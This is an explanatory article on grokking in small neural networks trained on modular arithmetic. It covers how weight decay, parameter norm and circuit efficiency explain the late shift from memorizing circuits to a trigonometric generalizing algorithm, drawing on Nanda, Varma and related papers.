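# Weight decay, parameter norm and the removal of memorizing circuits in grokking

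## What is grokking, and what does weight decay do to a network?

Grokking is delayed generalization in neural networks. The network first fits a small, fixed set of training examples almost perfectly but does little better than guessing on other examples of the same kind. Training continues on the same data with no apparent benefit, and much later the network's accuracy on the unseen examples climbs, often to 100%. A group at OpenAI first described the effect. Small grokking experiments have since become a standard way to test theories of generalization, because they run on a single graphics processor and researchers can work out in some detail what the trained network computes. Several proposed explanations rely on weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight in the network by a small fraction at each training step.

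### The modular addition task

Most of the experiments use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. To add two numbers between 0 and 112 modulo 113, you add them as usual and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. So 50 + 40 gives 90, but 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, and each has one right answer out of 113 possible answers. The experimenter trains the network on a random subset of the pairs and tests it on the rest.

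Nothing in the input marks the numbers as numbers. Each value from 0 to 112 enters the network as a separate symbol, so the fact that 41 follows 40 has to come out of the training pairs themselves, if it comes out at all. A network can get the training pairs right by storing each answer separately, or by computing a rule that covers the whole table. Stored answers are of almost no use on the test pairs. (The exception is a mirrored pair: a network that ignores the order of its inputs and has stored 100 + 50 also gets 50 + 100 right.)

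In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830. It was a very small relative of the networks behind language models, with 512 hidden units in its main processing block. Each training step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch, a full pass through the data. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands of steps, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 steps of a 40,000-step run. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) used the same modulus, network size and optimizer settings, so the two papers' numbers can be compared fairly directly.

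### The first observation

In the original experiments, reported in *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, on several polynomials, and on the composition of permutations of five objects. They compare the task to a Sudoku, because the network has to fill in the blanks of a partly completed table.

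Their best-known run trained a network on half of a division table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalizing until step 100,000, and accuracy on the held-out half took close to a million steps to catch up. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again. In an ordinary project, someone watching those curves would probably have diagnosed overfitting and stopped the run.

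The length of the delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For the permutation task, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing one percentage point of data added 40–50% to the median time to generalization but barely changed the time needed to fit the training examples. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose more or less together and the delay mostly disappeared. On one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the step budget, even with 95% of the table in the training set.

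Power and colleagues also compared ways of training, including dropout, added noise and different learning rates. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the number of examples the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. This result first drew attention to decay's role in grokking. But their million-step division run used no weight decay, which they had turned off to show how late generalization can begin. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, saw no grokking on modular addition without decay or some other form of regularization. The early evidence therefore indicates that decay speeds up grokking a great deal, but leaves open whether grokking requires it.

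### Why a network with every answer right keeps changing

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training examples. In grokking, test accuracy rises only after that loss has been close to zero for thousands of steps, so it is not obvious what still drives a large change inside the network.

Part of the answer lies in the loss function. For each question the network produces 113 raw scores, one for each possible answer; such a score is a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over the training examples. Write z for the logit of the right answer and zᵢ for the logits of the wrong ones. The loss on a single example is then

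log(1 + Σ exp(−(z − zᵢ)))

where the sum runs over the 112 wrong answers. The network's answer is correct as soon as z exceeds every zᵢ, but the loss also depends on the size of the lead.

If the right logit leads every wrong one by 5, the answer is correct and the loss is 0.56, compared with 4.73 for uniform guessing. Doubling all the logits raises the lead to 10 and lowers the loss to 0.005 without changing the answer. Tripling them lowers the loss to 0.00003. Varma and colleagues prove in general that once every training answer is right, multiplying all the logits by any constant above 1 lowers the loss. This is because every exponent in the loss formula is already negative, and the multiplication makes it more negative.

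Larger logits usually mean larger weights. In a plain network with κ layers and no constant terms, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the logits by c to the power κ. It also multiplies the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, by c. So if training minimizes only cross-entropy, such a network with every answer right can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights, and no finite weights minimize the loss.

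*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that a linear classifier's weights grow during training while their direction turns, extremely slowly, towards the separator that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest training examples. The textbook-style treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the scale diverging while the direction converges. Because the direction determines the classifier's answers, those answers can keep changing on unseen inputs long after the last training error has gone, even without weight decay. The theorem covers linear models and certain restricted cases of deeper ones, so it does not by itself explain why a transformer groks.

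A flat training loss is also weaker evidence that a network has settled than it seems, because very different networks can have the same loss. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a window they had chosen in advance, from step 4,500 to step 12,000. In every run, training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout the window and training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same window, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%. Their optimizer takes steps of fixed length regardless of the gradient's size, which keeps the weights moving on a plateau, so ordinary training may not show the effect as clearly.

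### Two versions of weight decay

Something has to stop the growth of the weights, and the older method is an L2 penalty. It adds to the loss one half of λ times the squared parameter norm, where λ sets the strength. The gradient of this penalty with respect to a weight w is simply λw. If g is the gradient of the cross-entropy and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, then one step of plain gradient descent is

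w ← w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

The right-hand side is weight decay, in which each update shrinks the weight by a fixed fraction and then takes the usual step. For plain gradient descent, the penalty and weight decay are equivalent.

Few people train transformers with plain gradient descent. The usual choice is Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Every weight then moves at a similar pace, whether its gradients are large or small. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out what this does to an L2 penalty. The term λw enters the gradient and Adam divides it along with everything else. If one weight has gradients a hundred times larger than another of the same size, the penalty shrinks it roughly a hundred times more slowly. Their remedy,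 AdamW, keeps the decay out of the division:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m and v are the two running averages, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. All weights now decay at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that for optimizers that rescale gradients unevenly this way, no L2 penalty reproduces the decoupled rule.

Momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one, is enough to make the penalty and decoupled decay behave differently, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes. For linear models with a squared loss, Kim (2026) finds in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* that the penalty acts faster than decoupled decay by a factor of 1/(1 − β), where β is the fraction of the previous step that is kept. At the common setting β = 0.9, this is a factor of ten. Kim's analysis does not extend to AdamW, but it is a reason for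 care when comparing grokking papers that report the same λ, because their weight decay may differ in strength.

A difference in notation causes similar trouble. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) explains that standard software libraries use the formula above. Loshchilov and Hutter originally wrote the shrinking factor as (1 − λ), without the learning rate. With the usual grokking settings of η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the original formula would set every weight to zero before each step, while the library formula removes a thousandth of each weight per step.

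### How long an unused weight lasts

Consider a weight that the training loss no longer acts on, so that its gradient is zero. Only the shrinking factor remains. Starting from w₀, after t steps the weight is

w = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ w₀ ≈ exp(−ηλt) w₀

The approximation holds when ηλ is small. An unused weight falls to about 37% of its starting size in 1/(ηλ) steps, which is its time constant. In the usual grokking setup this is 1,000 steps, and the weight halves about every 693. The networks of Nanda and colleagues generalize at roughly step 10,000. By then ten time constants have passed, and an unused weight has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000. Without decay, it would keep its starting size.

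"Untouched" is a strict condition under AdamW. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so a small but consistent gradient still produces a nearly full-size step. Decay fully dominates only when the gradient is almost zero or changes sign so often that it averages out.

Wang and Aitchison draw a more general conclusion from the same formula. Under AdamW, each weight is a running average of its own recent updates, and an update made t steps ago counts in proportion to exp(−ηλt). By step 10,000, almost nothing remains of the random initial weights or of the updates that first fitted the training examples. If the network still contains memorized answers at that point, the gradient of the training loss has been rebuilding them as weight decay shrinks them, and they will last only as long as that rebuilding continues.

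### Compact algorithms or whatever fits

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit as a part of a network's computation made up of components, and the connections between them, that together contribute to some behaviour. Varma and colleagues use the word for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, which is more convenient here. A network can contain several circuits at once. In modular addition, a memorizing circuit gives right answers only on the training pairs, while a generalizing circuit computes the sum for any pair. Varma and colleagues propose that the generalizing circuit produces larger logits with the same parameter norm, and that weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network towards it.

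If that is right, and if it holds beyond toy tasks, then training tends, given time, to replace many separate special cases with one general procedure. Alternatively, training may keep whatever fits the data, and the general solution found in modular addition may owe more to a tiny task, thousands of passes over the same data and unusually strong weight decay. The difference matters for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read algorithms out of a network's weights and activations. Nanda and colleagues could state their network's algorithm in a few lines of trigonometry. A network that had kept all its special cases might have no description much shorter than the list of them, and someone who found a neat algorithm inside it could easily mistake that for the whole mechanism. Researchers who hope to use such readings to check large language models for hidden or dangerous behaviour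 would face the same problem on a far larger scale. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative conclusions from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining, where the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes all differ.

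## What changes inside the network before it generalizes?

The long flat stretch of a test curve does not show whether anything useful is happening inside the network. To find out, Nanda and colleagues worked out what their fully trained network computes, then measured how much of that computation was already present in copies saved earlier in training.

### Addition by rotation

The finished network represents numbers as angles. Its embedding, a table that gives each number a list of 128 values, turns a number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency w equals 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so adding 1 to a moves the point k/113 of a full turn. After 113 such moves the point is back where it started, just as numbers wrap around in arithmetic modulo 113. The network uses five of the 56 possible frequencies, those with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and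 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

The middle layers add the two angles with the identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output layers then give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The logit for c is a weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

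An ordinary clock face makes a small case to work by hand. Take addition modulo 12 with k = 1, so that each number n becomes an angle of 30n degrees. To add 10 and 5, look up 300° and 150°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.866, and those of 150° are −0.866 and 0.5. The identities give

cosine of the sum: 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0

sine of the sum: (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

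The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, the position of 3, which is correct because 10 + 5 is 3 modulo 12. The score for a candidate c is 0 × cos(30c°) + 1 × sin(30c°). It equals 1 for c = 3, 0.866 for the neighbours 2 and 4, and −1 for 9 on the opposite side.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong ones at any single frequency. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is just short of a full turn of 113. At k = 35, the same wrong answer lies nearly opposite the right one and scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores well at both frequencies but only about −0.65 at a third frequency, k = 52.

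With one frequency, the right answer's logit is only 0.0015 higher than that of the closest wrong answer, and the network would have to multiply its logits by about 6,500 to get a lead of 10. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer's logit is 5 and the highest wrong one is 2.6, so a factor of about 4 is enough. Since larger logits usually require larger weights, a network that uses a handful of frequencies can usually reach the same lead with much smaller weights than a network that uses one.

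The identities require the network to multiply two inputs by each other, which is harder for a layer than multiplying inputs by fixed weights. Two of the network's four attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) do this approximately, and the units of the main processing block do more of the multiplication. Of the 512 units, 433 have activations that closely follow products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. The other two heads mostly enlarge the embedded values. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small, which makes it worthwhile to use two heads for amplification.

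### How well the description fits

A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits across the roughly 1.4 million combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer. The remaining 5% slightly raises the test loss, which fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ when Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the fitted formula.

A formula can fit well without describing the mechanism, so ablations tested it by deleting parts of the computation and measuring the effect. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no damage. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. In the hidden units that feed the logits, ten directions of activity, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, carried essentially all of the useful signal. Removing them raised the loss to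 5.27, above the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, showed the same pattern. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run.

### Two losses for two circuits

Once researchers know the key frequencies, they can use them to analyze earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues wrote the logits as a sum of waves in a and b and defined two measures of progress.

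Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything from its logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is the loss the network would have if only the generalizing circuit contributed to its logits.

Excluded loss does the opposite by deleting only the key frequencies and measuring the loss on the training pairs. This removes the generalizing circuit, and the researchers take whatever still gets the training answers right to be memorization. There is no reason for memorized answers to depend on five particular frequencies, so they should be spread across all frequencies, and deleting five should affect them little.

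They also tracked how unevenly the weights were spread over the frequencies, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. A high value means that a few frequencies hold almost all of the weight, a property called "Fourier sparsity".

### Three phases

In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases before the network settles down.

| Measure | Memorization (steps 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
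|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls quickly | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat and still high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Sum of squared weights | high by the end | falls smoothly | falls sharply |
| Fourier sparsity | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During memorization, the network fits its training pairs without the key frequencies. Excluded loss falls together with training loss, so deleting those frequencies barely raises the loss. All five networks finished this phase at about step 1,400 but went through the later phases at different times.

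The generalizing circuit forms during the long stretch when the test curve is flat. Training loss barely moves, but the network changes how it computes its answers. Excluded loss rises, which means the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies even for pairs it had memorized. Restricted loss falls over the same period, and deleting every frequency except the key ones at this stage improves the network's performance on unseen pairs.

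The generalizing circuit therefore forms well before test loss falls. Test loss stays high because the memorized material still adds its own logits on every pair. These logits help, or at least do no harm, on the training pairs, but on unseen pairs they are noise, and for thousands of steps they outweigh the output of a circuit that would give the right answer by itself.

The phases overlap a little more than their names suggest. Excluded loss rises during circuit formation and levels off during cleanup, so the memorized answers seem to lose most of their usefulness before cleanup begins. Cleanup probably removes what remains of the memorization, which no longer helps much with the training pairs but is still large enough to cause errors on pairs outside the training set.

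### Runs with more, less and no weight decay

The sum of squared weights falls throughout circuit formation and faster during cleanup, as expected if weight decay drives both phases. The timing alone is weak evidence of this, since many things change in a network over the same 14,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the trigonometric circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorization does, and Varma and colleagues later developed this idea into their theory of circuit efficiency.

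Their appendix reports runs with different amounts of weight decay. In a typical run with none, the network does not grok and excluded loss never rises. The excluded loss result is more informative because it means there was no sign that the generalizing circuit formed. If weight decay only removed memorized answers, a network without it should still build that circuit but fail to remove those answers.

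Among networks trained with weight decay, those with a higher decay strength λ grokked sooner. Grokking took around 20,000 steps at λ = 0.3, between 5,000 and 10,000 at λ = 1, and around 3,000 at λ = 3. (The appendix's text appears to swap the figures for λ = 0.3 and λ = 3, which contradicts its own plot and its statement that weaker decay slows grokking.) For addition modulo 53, networks never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. Nanda and colleagues suspect that such a small table is easy to memorize, so networks need stronger decay to reach the general solution.

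Dropout, a regularizer that switches off random hidden units during training, also led to grokking, and did so in all three runs at each of two settings. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights never led to grokking. The embeddings of the dropout networks were not sparse in frequency, so weight decay in particular may be partly responsible for the small number of key frequencies in networks trained with it.

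All these runs keep the same regularizer from the first step. None of them turns weight decay off after the generalizing circuit has formed, which would have tested whether cleanup in particular depends on weight decay.

### Memorization as a remainder

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the generalizing circuit but did not find out how the network stores its memorized answers, so in practice "the memorizing circuit" means whatever remains after they delete the key frequencies. Anything else in that remainder also counts as memorization. For example, the main network's embedding contains a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly use. And because the key frequencies come from the finished network, a wave that was useful at step 3,000 and then died out would be wrongly counted as memorization.

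One variant of the measure avoids part of this problem because it requires no knowledge of the final network. It deletes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest loss. The resulting curves look broadly similar, but they still do not show what memorization consists of.

The main measures also cannot predict grokking. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to old checkpoints, and that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs inside networks is retrospective. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell when the transition will come.

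### The same phases for other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule that combines any two into a third and an inverse that undoes each element. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the analysis to other groups. Their main case was the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where the result of applying two reorderings depends on which comes first. They trained a simpler network, without attention, on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of reorderings.

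Single angles are no longer enough here, so the algorithm represents each element a with a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The logit for a candidate c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). If c is right, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

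In the main network, a formula built from two such families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. That is less than in modular addition, but replacing the logits with the formula still cut the test loss by 70%. Restricted and excluded loss showed the same three phases over more training steps. Memorization lasted until about step 2,000, circuit formation until 87,000 and cleanup until 120,000. The sum of squared weights peaked at the end of memorization and then fell. Chughtai and colleagues report finding the matrix algorithm across seven groups and two architectures, though the families of matrices a network learned varied with its random starting weights.

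Some of their details fit less well with the idea that one circuit cleanly replaces the other. One of the two families in the main network assigns each reordering +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. This family is part of the general solution, though it cannot solve the task alone. The network had learned it by about step 250, in the middle of memorization and some 50,000 steps before the rest of the solution.

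Across 50 runs, networks learned the family of circuits called "standard" more often than a close relative of the same size, although the relative performs better for a given weight norm. If training simply settled on the circuit that needs the smallest weights, networks should learn the relative more often. Varma and colleagues' theory has to account for this result, perhaps because some circuits are easier for training to reach than others.

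### Other ways to add

Even in modular addition, networks do not all generalize by the same route. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. With ordinary attention, the network used the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock. They then held the attention weights constant, so that attention could no longer multiply its inputs. That network averaged the two points on the circle instead. The direction of the midpoint still determines a + b, and the logits become

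|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the Pizza algorithm, the extra factor shrinks towards zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and has hardly any direction. The network compensates by using several circles that fail on different pairs. With only one circle left, it got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three it got 91.4%. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

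Zhong and colleagues also found extra circles in the embedding that covered inputs the main circles handled poorly but contributed little to the network's answers. They conjecture that the extra circles formed early and that weight decay later pruned their influence. If so, cleanup removes redundant parts of the general solution as well as memorized answers.

How different the Clock and Pizza algorithms are depends on the level of description. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) observes that Zhong and colleagues checked the hidden layer's outputs on every input but did not explain how the layer computes them. The paper tries to explain this using numerical integration. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers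 a number from its remainders. In both, hidden units respond to roughly evenly spaced sets of numbers, and the network combines several such sets to identify the answer.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a quite different system, an image-generating model that had grokked addition on pictures of numbers.

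The small number of frequencies seems less universal. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) studied networks trained to add modulo 31, where only 15 frequencies exist. After ordinary training with Adam, networks needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their test accuracy. Networks trained with an alternative learning rule called DFC needed 9.3, more than half of the total.

For multiplication, sparsity also depends on the choice of waves. An earlier study found all frequencies in use and no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) repeats the analysis with waves suited to multiplication. The choice also matters for the progress measures, because restricted and excluded loss can separate two circuits only if the researcher has found a description in which one of them takes up only a few terms.

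### How early the algorithm is there

Later work tends to place the origin of the generalizing circuit earlier in training. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-layer network in which every hidden unit ends up with a single frequency. They prove, for a simplified version of training, that the frequencies within a unit compete. The frequency that starts out strongest and whose incoming and outgoing waves are best aligned comes to dominate, so the random initial weights largely determine which frequencies the network uses.

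When some pairs are missing from the training set, a distorted form of the same competition produces memorization. Generalization then follows in two stages, in which weight decay prunes the leftover noise and refines the waves. This supports the role Nanda and colleagues gave to weight decay, but it makes the memorizing and generalizing circuits less distinct, because both develop from the same process.

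*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports on networks trained on data with so many wrong labels that they never generalized, scoring 0.40% on the task. Their weights still contained waves whose offsets, or phases, were related in the right way for addition. An idealized network built from those phases scored 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. That may be slightly too strong, since the phases were clearly in the weights but the idealized network also supplied clean waves that the trained networks lacked.

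Researchers understand less about why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that a network's ability to add with Fourier features does not imply that gradient descent must learn them, and that the analysis by He and colleagues assumes the Fourier description it is meant to explain.

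## Why would weight decay favour the generalizing circuit?

Once a network has memorized its training pairs, larger weights still lower the cross-entropy loss while weight decay shrinks them, so training settles where the two effects cancel out. If the network contains several circuits, each has to reach this balance. Varma and colleagues argue that some circuits are larger than others at this balance, and that this difference explains grokking.

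They call a circuit efficient if it turns small weights into large logits. Extra norm in an efficient circuit lowers the loss by more than the same norm elsewhere, so the efficient circuit should end up stronger. Grokking then needs three ingredients:

1. Two kinds of circuit fit the training data, and only one of them also works on unseen inputs.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, so it reaches the same training loss with a smaller parameter norm.
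3. The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly than the memorizing one.

*Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a dialogue between the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry, gives a simple reason why weight decay would favour the generalizing circuit. A generalizing circuit uses the same weights to raise the right logit on every training pair, while a memorizing circuit needs some additional norm for each pair. If so, memorization requires more norm as the training set grows, and Varma and colleagues based their experimental predictions on this.

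### How norm moves from one circuit to the other

When a network has just finished memorizing, its loss is small but would still fall slightly if the correct logit rose by one more unit. The memorizing circuit has stopped growing because the larger weights needed for that unit would increase the weight decay penalty by exactly as much as the loss would fall. A generalizing circuit that is still weak also raises the correct logits on the training pairs, so one more unit of logit from it would lower the loss by the same amount. If that unit adds less to the weight decay penalty, gradient descent strengthens the generalizing circuit.

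As the generalizing circuit grows, the total logit rises, and each further unit of logit reduces the training loss by less. This reduction no longer justifies the weight decay penalty on the memorizing circuit at its current size, so that circuit shrinks. It keeps shrinking until a further unit of logit would add the same penalty from either circuit, or until the memorizing circuit is gone. The total parameter norm falls because most of the logit now comes from the generalizing circuit, which can produce the same logit with a smaller norm.

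Varma and colleagues followed one randomly chosen run in detail. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm peaked. By about step 1,500 the norm had dropped and the generalizing circuit's logit for the right answer had overtaken the memorizing circuit's. Test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the norm was also lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 tracked runs with a clear delay.

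*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) asks whether a smaller norm leads to a better solution, or whether a network that has found the better solution can then reduce its norm without losing accuracy. The efficiency account is closer to the second possibility, because it explains the fall in norm as a result of the more efficient circuit taking over.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) raises a more direct objection by reporting networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm rose throughout training, so grokking does not require a falling norm. But this result does not test efficiency, which compares the norms of two circuits at the same logit. Without weight decay the logits can keep growing, so the norm should rise whichever circuit produces them.

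### What a stronger circuit costs

Varma and colleagues wrote down a minimal model to find out how far the exchange goes. In it, the network's logits are a weighted sum of the logits of its circuits. A circuit's weight w is its strength, and P is its parameter norm at w = 1, measured after scaling all circuits to give the same average logit. A lower P means a more efficient circuit. They use P instead of the ratio of logits to norm because that ratio can change as a circuit gets stronger.

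The cost of strengthening a circuit comes from the scaling rule for plain networks with κ layers, whose logits grow as the power κ of the weights. To multiply the logits by w, such a network has to multiply its weights by w^(1/κ), and the circuit's norm becomes w^(1/κ)·P. With one generalizing circuit (G) and one memorizing circuit (M), the quantity to minimize is

cross-entropy(w_G + w_M) + (α/2)·(P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ))

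where α is the strength of weight decay. The cross-entropy depends only on the sum of the weights because the model assumes that both circuits give identical logits on the training data. Only the second term distinguishes them.

The outcome depends on how much the weight decay penalty rises for one more unit of logit as a circuit grows. This increase is proportional to P² w^(2/κ − 1). If κ is below 2, the exponent is positive, so the first bit of logit from any circuit adds almost no penalty and later bits add more. Using both circuits then minimizes the penalty. If κ is above 2, the exponent is negative, so each further unit of logit adds less penalty the larger the circuit is, which favours putting everything into one. The threshold is 2 because weight decay penalizes the square of the norm. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma agreed with the host's comparison of the two cases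 to diminishing and increasing returns on an investment.

Theorem D.4 in the paper makes this exact for any number of circuits. For ordinary weight decay, and leaving aside the case where every weight is zero, the minimum of the loss has one of two forms:

- If κ is 2 or more, every circuit whose P is above the lowest has a weight of zero.
- If κ is between 0 and 2, every circuit keeps some weight, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

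The proof moves small amounts of weight between circuits. Such a transfer leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, so at the minimum no transfer can reduce the decay term. For κ below 2, this means that the price of another unit must be equal across circuits:

P_G² w_G^((2−κ)/κ) = P_M² w_M^((2−κ)/κ)

Solving for the weights gives the formula in the theorem. For κ of 2 or more, moving all of an inefficient circuit's weight to the most efficient one always lowers the penalty, so no mixture can be the minimum. Neither result depends on the decay strength α, so stronger decay lowers the total logit without changing each circuit's share of it.

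### When memorization disappears and when some remains

Suppose the generalizing circuit has P = 1 and the memorizing circuit has P = 2, with κ = 1.2. The exponent is −2.4/0.8 = −3, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/8, or 8 to 1. The table gives the total squared norm for several ways of dividing nine units of logit between the two circuits.

| Generalizing / memorizing units | κ = 1.2 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
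|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 9 | 155.8 | 36 | 17.3 |
| 4.5 / 4.5 | 61.3 | 22.5 | 13.6 |
| 8 / 1 | 36 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 / 0 | 38.9 | 9 | 4.3 |

At κ = 1.2, removing the last unit of memorization would raise the squared norm from 36 to 38.9. Weight decay therefore leaves some of the memorizing circuit in place, even though that circuit needs twice the norm of the generalizing circuit at full strength. At κ = 2, each unit of logit always adds 1 to the squared norm if it comes from the generalizing circuit and 4 if it comes from the memorizing circuit, so the network with the smallest norm contains no memorization.

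What remains of the memorizing circuit does little harm to accuracy. With 8 units from the generalizing circuit and 1 from the memorizing circuit, the right answer to a training pair leads all 112 wrong ones by 9, and the loss is 0.014. On a test pair, the memorizing circuit adds its unit to a wrong answer. The right answer still leads by at least 7, but the loss is 0.037. Varma told AXRP that the theory predicts a small gap like this between training and test performance when κ is low enough, even on large training sets, and that the gap does occur.

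The right value of κ for a real network is unclear. Varma and colleagues at first expected norm and logits to follow the power law in their model, but they reported in the online discussion of the paper that nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict this. They added that their measurements might be misleading, because the memorizing logits came from networks trained on random labels, which may differ from memorizing circuits in networks that grok. The 8-to-1 ratio is therefore best taken as an illustration. The distinction behind it may be more reliable, since it only requires knowing whether a circuit's squared norm grows faster or slower than its logits.

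### A simulation with two circuits

Varma and colleagues then checked that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking. They replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables. One gives the right answer on every pair, and the other gives the right answer on training pairs but a confident wrong answer on test pairs. Gradient descent adjusts only the strength of each table, and P and κ have the same values as in the example above.

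Each circuit's strength is defined as the product of two factors to control how fast it learns. The gradient on one factor is proportional to the other, so a circuit with a small factor starts slowly. The first factor starts at 0 in both circuits, while the second starts at 1 in the memorizing circuit and 0.005 in the generalizing one. After one training step, the memorizing circuit is about 40,000 times stronger than the generalizing one.

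With these settings, the simulation produces the usual grokking curves. The memorizing circuit quickly lowers training loss while test loss stays high. The generalizing circuit becomes noticeable only around step 2,500. It then takes over from the memorizing circuit, and both the total norm and test loss fall.

Varma and colleagues ran two controls, each removing one ingredient. In the first, they raised the generalizing circuit's P from 1 to 4, making it less efficient than the memorizing circuit. They report that the generalizing circuit never grew and that test loss stayed high. By their theorem, the minimum would still give it an eighth of the memorizing circuit's weight, which is too little to change any test answer. In the second, they restored P to 1 and started both circuits with a second factor of 1, so that the network learned them at equal speed. Test loss then fell almost together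 with training loss. In this model, efficiency determines which circuit ends up stronger, and the difference in learning speed causes the delay before test loss falls.

The simulation cannot explain that difference in speed, because Varma and colleagues set it by hand. Varma tentatively suggested on AXRP that the network can memorize each pair independently, and each memorized pair is useful immediately, whereas a generalizing circuit needs several parts that are of little use without each other. In the trigonometric algorithm, for example, an embedding at one frequency does not help until later layers multiply and read out the same frequency. Each part therefore receives only a weak gradient until the others have formed. Some gradient must exist at the start, and Varma thinks the random initial weights may contain faint versions of the circuit, but regards this as an open question.

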